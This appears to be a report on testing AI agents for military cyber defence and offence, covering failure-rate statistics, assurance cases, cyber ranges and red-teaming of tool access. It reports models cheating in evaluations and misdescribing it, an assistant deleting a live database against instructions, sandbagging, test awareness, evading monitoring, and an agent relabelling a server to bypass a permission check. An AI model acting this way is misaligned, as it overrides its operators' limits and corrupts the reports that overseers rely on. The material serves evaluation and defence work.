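They conclude that the weak part of an assurance case for an agent is the argument, more than the claims or the evidence. A programme can state clearly what its agent must do and run every required test, yet have no good reason to expect the fielded agent to behave like the tested one. They cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models and obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Both low figures were sound evidence about the separate models, but it would have been wrong to argue from them that the combination was safe.

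Richard and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They inferred the weaknesses from documents and the properties of agents, without testing a real military system. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and many of the methods proposed for the ten claims appear only in preprints. The study is good evidence that published practice lacks the necessary argument, but weaker evidence that nobody could supply one.

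It also concerns command and control, where agents maintain a picture of the battlefield, plan operations and propose where to send units. Much of it carries over to cyber operations, because the agents have the same parts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes security agents that keep memories, call tools and work through long tasks. Some researchers covered in the survey propose giving each agent a single stage of the defence. That would help testers with the first cluster in the table, because each agent would be easier to specify, but it would make the third cluster harder by creating more handovers between agents.

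Testers of a network-defence agent have a large advantage over testers of a planning agent. A tester who planted an intruder knows which machine it is on, whereas officers can disagree about which of two campaign plans is better. The tester can also reset a copied network and run the trial again overnight. But the base's agent isolates a laptop before anyone has checked its decision, while the agents in the study mostly make recommendations that staff can reject. An intruder can also write some of what the base's agent reads. Testers of the fuel agent have less of the testing advantage because they cannot faithfully copy a foreign network they have only partly seen.

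### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers want to know how often the base's agent isolates a server without permission. They run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, one trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and n independent trials have a chance of (1 − p)^n of all being clean. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

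(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent. Testers need about 3,000 clean runs to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to claim one below 1 in 10,000. Kaur's exact figures are 299, 2,995 and 29,956. Testers who accept less confidence need fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to AI controllers trained by trial and reward. It gives about 45 clean runs for a limit of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, whereas 95 per cent confidence would take 59.

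Testers with 20 copies of a network could put a network-defence agent through 30,000 ten-minute runs in under eleven days. But inventing 30,000 intrusions that really differ is much harder.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that applying the rule to side effects that were never observed in a trial can make them seem more common than they are. The limit also covers only failures that testers would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, therefore tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If testers on the base checked only that the infected laptop went offline, they would miss a server that the agent also isolated.

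The same reasoning applies when there are failures. The agent missed 12 of 200 intrusions, or 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound on its true failure rate is about 9.6 per cent. The result could also be bad luck, since an agent that met the 95 per cent criterion would do this badly about 30 per cent of the time. The evaluators were right that the agent fell short in the trial, but they would need a larger trial to be confident that it falls short in general.

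The number of runs needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a decision-maker who initially thinks an AI system is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, and who considers wrongly fielding it a hundred times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. That person would need 92,097 runs without a failure before fielding it.

### Long operations and rare failures

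Small error rates add up over a long operation. If an agent gets each action right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 500 actions without error with probability 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of such operations without error, it could make only about one error in 50,000 actions. By the rule of three, testers would need about 150,000 independent, error-free actions to support that claim.

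Many errors matter little, such as a mistyped search that the fuel agent might simply repeat. The calculation matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as entering a hospital's network in a third country, and testers should count those separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would have a good average. They also tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes in conditions. A new model's higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that it behaves more consistently.

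Rabanser and colleagues point to civil aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers therefore also have to argue from the design, for instance by using independent backups whose failure rates they can measure separately. Agent designers can do something similar by giving the harness a safeguard that works regardless of the model's output.

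### Repeated runs and chosen inputs

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose testers produce 300 runs by writing 12 intrusion scripts and making 25 variants of each. If the agent misreads one variant, it will probably misread others from the same script. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per script and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 runs count as about 88 independent runs, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. If all variants of a script gave the same result, testers would have only 12 independent runs and a ceiling of 22 per cent. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, but ignoring the correlation between variants always makes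 a clean record seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Repeating the same intrusion shows how much the agent varies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for a small and now old model, a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5 per cent of prompts. Testers need repeats to catch this, but they can't count the repeats as new intrusions. Nor can they count 500 linked actions in one operation as 500 trials, as Singh also points out. Dependence between actions also affects the 61 per cent figure. If errors cluster, more operations will finish without one, but those that go wrong will contain many.

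The formula treats inputs in the field as random draws from the same population as the test inputs, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose the agent overlooks an intruder in one pattern of activity out of 10,000. If intruders picked patterns at random, the agent would miss one intrusion in 10,000. An intruder who has found the pattern will use it every time, and the agent will miss every one of those intrusions. If the agent runs on a public model, the intruder can search for the pattern on a private copy, where the base can't see the attempts.

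Against such an intruder, testers need to know how hard it is to find a failing input with a given amount of time, skill and access. They can learn this from attack campaigns, in which each attempt builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, but that one trial can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a team would defeat a weak agent 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the agent is sound rise by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed list of prompts to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 results without a failure to get as much evidence.

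Those percentages are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own. The testers could repeatedly hide a known flaw in a copy of the agent and count how often the team finds it. Without that check, a failed campaign may show only that the team was not very good.

### An assurance case for one narrow claim

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for building assurance cases in the US Department of Defense. Most of them worked in the department's chief AI office. The top-level claim for every system is that, throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks when used in its defined role and conditions. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and plan how to support them, then test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the case. After the system is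 fielded, developers monitor and reassess it.

The process combines reviews that separate offices usually carry out. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's machinery, while neither asks whether misleading sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. But Kapusta and colleagues set no pass marks and let each programme choose its test methods, so two programmes could follow the process properly and accept very different risks.

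The 200 trials fall far short of supporting the top-level claim for the base's agent. A narrower, more realistic claim is that version 3 of the agent does not isolate a server on the base without the duty operator's approval. The agent's designers could have put this rule in its instructions, but Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The designers instead added a permission check to the harness. The check is ordinary code that looks up the command's target in the base's inventory and blocks the command if the target is a server and the operator has not approved.

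In this invented case, the testers have four pieces of evidence. Engineers have proved mathematically that the check never passes a command against a listed server without approval. They have also confirmed that the isolation command cannot bypass the check. In 3,000 varied trials where a server looked infected and the operator did not answer, no server lost its connection. An outside team that had found most of the flaws planted in practice copies spent two weeks trying to get a server isolated, and failed.

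The argument is that the agent can isolate a machine only through the check, and the check stops it from isolating a server without approval, so it doesn't matter whether the model misjudges the server, recognises the test or falls for an intruder's trick. By themselves, the 3,000 trials would support only a ceiling of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Here they are used mainly to find out whether the engineers overlooked a way around the check. Because the argument doesn't depend on the model's judgement, much of it would still hold if Cyber Command put a different model in the same harness.

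The case must also state its doubts:

| What could make the claim false | What the testers did | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists a server as a workstation | Compared the inventory with the network before the trials | Staff may mislabel a machine they add later |
| The agent cuts off a server by other means, such as changing a firewall rule | Measured whether each server stayed connected, whatever command the agent used | A new model might find a method that this one never tried |
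| Somebody alters the permission check | Compared the harness's fingerprint with the approved one at every start | An insider might change both |
| An intruder forges the operator's approval | Had the outside team try to do so | Two weeks may be too short |

A change to the tools or the network should reopen the case, and so should a new model, because of the firewall doubt.

The claim is useful but limited, because an agent that never isolated anything would satisfy it, and so would one whose operator approved every request without reading it. The commander needs a second claim about how often the agent catches intruders, and a third about how often it cuts off healthy machines. Both depend on the model's judgement, so the evidence for them has to come from samples, and all four premises linking the copied network to the base have to hold.

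### Human analysts and ordinary malware are not proven either

The commander could object that nobody puts an analyst through 3,000 trials. Analysts qualify on a few tasks, get tired, and know when an examiner is watching. Attack tools without AI, such as NotPetya, have also gone badly wrong. If the base rejects an agent for missing a standard that its analysts have never met, it may keep the worse defence. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk, and ask only whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

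The objection is right for many actions. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the operator can reconnect it within minutes. A fair test would give the analysts the same 200 intrusions, then compare how many intrusions they and the agent miss and how many healthy machines they cut off. If the analysts catch 170 and cut off as many healthy machines as the agent does, the agent's 188 is a good reason to use it, even though it fell short of the 95 per cent criterion.

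The objection is weaker when an agent works much faster than people. Eubank's figures of two days for an agent and six months for an officer would make the agent about 90 times as fast. At the same error rate per decision, it would make about 90 times as many errors a day, and the duty operator would have no more time to catch them.

Copies of an agent can also fail together. Suppose 100 bases use agents that each have a 1 per cent chance of missing a certain attack. If their failures are independent, an attack on all the bases will succeed at about one of them. If the agents share a model and the weakness lies in that model, there may be a 1 per cent chance that the attack succeeds at all 100. The average is the same, but the Army can help one base far more easily than 100. Analysts who trained at the same school also share some blind spots, though probably fewer than copies of a model do.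 Richard and colleagues warn that tests of a single system cannot show this danger, and suggest buying from more than one supplier. That helps only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes, which the Army could check by running them on the same intrusions.

The comparison with ordinary malware also fails because testers can read a conventional attack tool's code before its release, and if nobody does, the fault lies with the people who skipped the check. Testers have no such code to read for the fuel agent's choice of targets, and trials alone can only put an upper bound on its failure rate. For targets the agent must never touch, such as hospitals, testers also need a block in the harness, like the one that protects the base's servers.

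## Measuring what a system can do, and whether it shows it under test

The commander's figure of 188 correct isolations out of 200 could be misleading even if the copied network matched the base perfectly. The testers may have failed to draw out the agent's full ability, or the agent may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. Most of the public evidence on both problems comes from tests that AI companies, universities and government institutes have run on offensive agents.

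### Capability, propensity and effectiveness

Capability is what a system can do with given tools, time and instructions. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Effectiveness is how much it contributes to a mission with real staff, networks and opponents. The fuel agent's ability to break into the scheduling server is a capability, and a habit of taking a shorter route through a civilian airline's computers would be a propensity. Neither is enough to establish whether the adversary's tanks will run short of fuel, because the depot may go back to scheduling deliveries on paper.

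A measured propensity depends heavily on the situation the tester sets up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the company's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Also in September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. Both findings can be right because the situations differed. A tester who wants to know what the fuel agent would do near an airline's network has to build such a network for the test.

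A system's effectiveness also depends on the people who use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a Pentagon research programme on AI for air combat in which expert test pilots could override the AI. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A duty operator who kept reconnecting laptops that the base's agent had rightly isolated would similarly make the agent less effective.

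### Single challenges, simulated networks and live ones

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a string of characters in a computer system, and the agent must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Testers can run many of these challenges cheaply and score them automatically, but the challenges soon become too easy to tell models apart. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in solve rates from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within twenty months. Each challenge also tests a narrow skill, whereas an intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. The same paper cites scores of about 70 per cent on tests of security knowledge, but 20 to 40 per cent on attacks with several steps.

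A cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, tests an agent on the full sequence of steps in an attack. Its builders planted the flaws, so they know which routes lead to the target and how far the agent got. They can also reset the range and run the attack again. Ranges usually leave out the ordinary activity of a real network, such as staff logging in at odd times and defenders noticing suspicious behaviour.

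Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a live test in which ARTEMIS, a group of agents, did penetration testing (authorised break-ins that show an owner where a network is weak) on a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform rather than the live one. The copy's detection systems exactly mirrored the real ones, and every model found something worth fixing.

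Nobody knows how many flaws a live network contains, so testers can't calculate what share of them an agent found. Few owners would let an agent shut down a server they need just to see whether it could. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still argues for trials in government cyber defence, because synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

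### AISI's 32-step range

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to measure how far an agent can carry an attack without help. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. Each agent has a simple, standard harness and the usual penetration-testing tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

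AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the first range, though this is not a timed result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

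| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

With only ten runs each, two equally capable versions of Mythos Preview would still differ by three or more completions of The Last Ones in about 26 per cent of comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. GPT-5.5's score also changed between AISI's reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* records 2 of 10 in the first, and the next gave 3 of 10.

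Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so an agency that approved "Mythos Preview" based on the April result could have run a model more capable of attacks than the one AISI described.

Later results on the range are for models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. AISI does not appear to have published a score for GPT-6 Astra on The Last Ones by early October, although it has since compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

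The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. This result is useful mainly as a minimum for the fuel agent, which has to stay unnoticed in a military network.

### Active defenders and the cost of being noticed

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a more realistic task. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys that are not on the attack route. Some ranges also have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services meant to reveal intruders), or a simulated defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans. Starting from one machine with no map of the network, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks on average, the best result of the six models tested.

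Agents could rewrite their malicious code and get back in after antivirus software removed it, but they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. A count of captured machines leaves out these alerts, although in a real operation the first honeypot could expose the intrusion and the flaw that made it possible. Testers of the fuel agent could instead count how many machines it captures before the first alert that a competent defender would act on.

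Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders. Without defenders, an attacker running Claude Opus 4.6 took all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 flags on a larger one. With a defender in control of every machine, the attacker took no flags on either network. Across all their scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41–100 per cent without defenders to 0–55 per cent with them.

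The defenders had large advantages. They knew the whole network and its administrators' passwords. On two ranges from a company that supplies armed forces and employs some of the paper's authors, they also had a 30-minute head start. On the network with 30 flags, the winning defenders set firewalls that made every server unreachable. By the paper's measure this was a perfect defence, but on an army base it would be an outage. Testers of a defending agent therefore have to measure whether the network still works for its users.

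### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

AI companies also test cyber capability to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them, with suitable tools but no human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

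On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, meaning that its tests had not shown the model to be below the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold by the first route. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level.

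Campus Technology reports that Astra got a perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark, did well on a new internal test, and found two previously unknown flaws. The new test matters because a model may have seen the answers to an older one during training. The flaws matter for the same reason, since nobody had published a solution to copy. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38 per cent), and Sol solved 34 (15 per cent).

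OpenAI produced much of this evidence itself and took part in the rest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks without causing the same alarm. Irregular's result gives some independent support for a big improvement, but Astra still failed 140 of the 226 challenges. The "Critical" label means only that the model can do certain dangerous things. A commander would still have to find out how often it succeeds, how easily it can be detected and whether it attacks the right server.

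### Drawing out the most a model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a system can do. Commercial models usually come with safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. With the safeguards on, a poor score may show only that they worked, so AISI switches off the developers' classifiers for its cyber tests. In one exercise it also gave agents open internet access, which a capable human attacker would have. This access carries risks, since agents in the exercise acted against real people and organisations. An armed force that buys a model without the usual safeguards needs test results for that version.

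Refusals raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues left 12 runs out of Claude Opus 4.7's score that the model had stopped for safety reasons. If those runs had counted as failures, the score would have reflected the model's willingness to attack as well as its skill.

The computing budget can matter as much as the safeguards. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, but acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and on the sixth once the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

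Better information and a better harness also improve an agent's performance. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 details of the weaknesses in their networks, its success rate rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which adversaries improved an agent's capability by over 40 per cent within a fixed computing budget. A state intelligence service could do all of this, and it might already have a map of the network.

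Technical failures during a test can make a system look less capable than it is. On a commercial cyber range with 27 flags, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most one flag because the connection failed or a tool froze. The best run captured eight flags.

A success is strong evidence that a system can do something under the tested conditions, as long as it did not cheat, but a failure can have many causes besides lack of ability. When Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April, AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached that equipment. The newer version completed the range a month later.

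To argue that the fuel agent could not disable a power station, testers would have to show that the test was solvable, that the tools worked, and that the agent still failed when given larger budgets, hints and several good harnesses. Even then, someone could later disprove the claim with a better harness.

An elicited score measures how dangerous a system could be. It can overstate how useful the system will be to its owner, because the agent on the base will run with its filters on, a limited budget and no hints. The commander therefore needs two results, one from the agent as the base will use it and one from the same model with every restraint removed. The second shows what an intruder who took over the agent could do with it.

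### How the treatment of cheating can decide the result

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 the research non-profit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

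AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that achieves a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cheating.

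Cheating is not always obvious. An agent run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags (70 per cent), until they found that it had looked up published solutions. They could verify only 14 (52 per cent). Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

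The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the fuel agent's task is to exploit a flaw in the scheduling server, but it steals the password from the testers' own control computer instead. The agent hasn't shown that it can exploit the flaw, but it has shown that it can break into a computer nobody told it to attack, which is both a capability and a breach of its scope. A single pass-or-fail score leaves out one of these facts, so testers should record the intended skill, the outcome and the breach separately, and publish the result under each scoring rule.

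### Systems that act differently when tested

Three kinds of behaviour can distort a test, and they need different remedies:

- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may change nothing, but it can make a propensity test too optimistic if the model is more careful when it expects an examiner.
- Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes a capability score too low.
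- Gaming the score, as in the cheating cases, makes a capability score too high. A model can do this without any thought of being tested, simply because the shortcut is there.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden goals, reported that a measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Researchers usually measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This method misses cases where a model recognises a test but does not mention it. A remark also does not prove that recognising the test changed what the model did. To find that out, testers have to change the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same.

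In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw ran inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators, and when some of the research there had taken place. An agent that knows it is inside a testing institute can easily infer that it is being tested, though the experiment did not measure whether the agent then behaved differently.

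A model's written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In September 2026, after tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI called for auditing methods that do not rely only on a model's reasoning, according to Campus Technology. The company found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in unrelated text.

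The agent might detect that the copy of the base's network is artificial because no ordinary user ever logs in, all the machines are a day old, or every intrusion uses the same tool. Testers could run the same intrusion with and without these signs. If the agent asked the duty operator before isolating a server when the network looked artificial, but not when it looked real, its clean test record would be poor evidence of how it would behave on the real network. Testers could also stage harmless intrusions on the real network, at times known only to a few people. That wouldn't work for the fuel agent, because its real network belongs to an adversary.

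Sandbagging is harder to catch by comparing results, because a model that deliberately underperforms on every test looks like a weak model. Testers can look for strange patterns, such as an agent solving hard intrusions but failing easy ones, or for a jump in performance after brief training on the task. AISI compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which investigators try to uncover behaviour that others have hidden in a model.

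### Apollo's proposals for national-security testing

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes tests for scheming, which it defines as pursuing misaligned goals while hiding true capabilities or objectives. The memorandum is addressed to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and NIST, which the White House had told to refine their assurance frameworks. It starts from two principles in those frameworks, that a model should be reliable, behaving as its developers and users intend, and governable, staying under their control so they can shut it down if necessary.

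For reliability, testers would look for eight kinds of behaviour, including disabling oversight, copying out what the model believes are its own weights, deliberately underperforming, committing sabotage, secretly using restricted tools and lying about its actions. For governability, they would test the controls around the model, assuming that it is scheming undetected. Apollo's point that failing to find scheming does not prove its absence is a good reason for the second set of tests.

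Testers would first test the system during development, in a controlled environment. They would then repeat the tests in operational testing, starting with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes, and send the system back to development if it behaved worryingly. Agencies would record their expected results beforehand. Until new guidance arrived, they could put acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes.

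Much of this is practical for the base's agent. Testers can check whether it edits its own logs, and whether the kill switch works when the agent has a reason to keep going. The fuel agent is harder to test this way because its job is to gain privileges secretly, sabotage servers and perhaps disable the monitoring software that would expose it. A test that counts such acts as scheming would fail a working weapon, so testers have to distinguish what the agent does to the target from what it does to its own commanders.

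A more basic objection is that a model capable of scheming might also recognise the tests for it. Apollo's gradual approach does not remove the problem, because good behaviour when little is at stake is weak evidence of good behaviour when a lot is. Testing the controls is less vulnerable to this objection, since it doesn't require the model to reveal anything. Critics could add that Apollo runs evaluations like these itself and so has an interest in agencies requiring them. That is a reason for agencies to use more than one evaluator, but it doesn't weaken the argument for testing controls.

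Acceptable failure rates are the least developed part of the proposal. A contract could allow a system to secretly use a restricted tool once in 1,000 runs, but somebody would have to justify that number, and testers would need thousands of runs to check it.

### Verification between states

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, from June 2026, compares verifying another country's military AI with inspecting missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. No comparable reading of a model's weights and code shows whether it will escalate a conflict or ignore an order.

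The article suggests that states first agree on what to show one another, such as weights, code, training data and logs, while protecting secrets. They could begin by tracking the computing power each uses for military AI, as inspectors now track nuclear material.

Measuring computing power shows how much a state trains or runs, but very little about what its agents will do. A team could turn an ordinary commercial model into an attack agent with a new harness and almost no extra training. The article concedes that a civilian and a military model can look the same. Its evidence of dangerous behaviour is also only loosely related to cyber operations. It cites two studies that put models in the role of national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated, and some of the twelve in the other launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models included GPT-4, Claude-2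 and o3-mini, which are now old, and acting as a simulated head of state is a different task from operating as an agent on a fuel network.

An army's own problem is also easier than the comparison with missile inspectors suggests. The US Army can run its agent thousands of times on a copied network, change the clues and read every log, which no foreign inspector could do. Its position is closer to the inspector's when it rents a model through a company's service, because it can't examine the weights.

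### Mystic Depot and secret benchmarks

Early in 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a request called Mystic Depot, the Pentagon's main public attempt to build common tests. According to ExecutiveGov, they asked companies for a harness that can connect to any vendor's model, run tests on it and report the results. They also asked for methods of writing benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The benchmarks must resist gaming, have clear scoring criteria and distinguish between levels of performance.

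Michael Peck reports in Military Times that, besides measuring capability, the harness must compare how people perform alone, how AI performs alone and how the two perform together. It must also simulate damaged networks and automatically attack the AI with hostile prompts, and it must not favour any vendor or type of model. If it worked as described, it could show whether the duty operator and the base's agent do better together than either does alone.

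Testing every model in a common harness makes comparisons fairer but can understate what a model can do, because it may do worse in a harness it was not built for. Liu and colleagues therefore paired each model with its own harness where one existed. The results would also come from the government's harness, while the base will run the model in a different one. Mystic Depot could help the Army choose a model, but the Army would still have to test the agent it builds.

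Secrecy keeps a benchmark's answers out of training data and off the internet, where the agent with 19 flags found its solutions. But it also leaves fewer outsiders able to spot a broken task or an odd scoring rule. If the model runs on a company's computers, that company can see the benchmark, because every question passes through them. To keep top secret tasks secret, the government would need a copy of the model in its own environment and a supply of new tasks for the next version.

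Companies had until 24 March to respond. Both accounts predate the deadline, so they describe what the Pentagon wanted, not what it has bought. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, a civilian agency, launched its own AI Technology Evaluation in July, which will grade models on exclusive data. Data that model developers have never seen would help reduce contamination in both programmes, but it would not by itself stop an agent from attacking the computer that holds the answers.

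## Red-teaming tool access and limits of authority

Testers of tool access distinguish an agent's capability, permission, authority and behaviour, because these can differ. Capability is what the agent is able to do. Permission is what its credentials (passwords, keys and accounts) and the network's controls let it do. Authority is what the people responsible for it have ordered or approved, which may not include touching a server whose password it holds. Behaviour is what the agent does, and an agent that can break into a server may not do so.

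On the army base, the agent's permission to isolate machines was originally wider than its authority. Only its behaviour kept it within that authority until the harness's permission check began to block unapproved isolations of servers. If an agent's credentials don't let it carry out its orders, it may look for a workaround. If its capability exceeds its permission, it may be able to defeat the control meant to stop it. A tool-access test checks for all of these gaps before an intruder or an operational failure exposes them.

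### How to test tool access

Testers start by listing every tool and credential the agent holds, and any it could pick up while working. An agent that runs commands on a suspect laptop may find an administrator's password in a forgotten script, which would give it more access than anyone intended. Testers can plant fake passwords and watch whether the agent tries them.

Next, the red team checks what the agent can do by combining tools. Twelve tools make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so it is quicker to work backwards from an outcome the commander has forbidden. Suppose the base's agent may isolate workstations but not servers, and can also correct entries in the machine inventory. The permission check relies on that inventory, so the agent could relabel a server as a workstation and then isolate it, even though each tool works as designed.

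Tracing has to cover network connections as well as passwords. In a later AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, a setup error gave two OpenAI models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The models had no login credentials, so a list of credentials would have been empty and would have missed the error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI had to describe the result as starting from "assumed compromise".

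The testers then write the scope as rules that somebody could check from the record alone, which "Act proportionately" is too vague to allow. For the base, a checkable rule would be that no machine listed as a server at midnight may lose its connection unless the duty operator has approved that machine by name in the past 15 minutes. The rule applies no matter which command cut the connection, and freezing the list at midnight prevents the relabelling trick. The rules also need a default for anything they don't cover and an instruction for when nobody answers.

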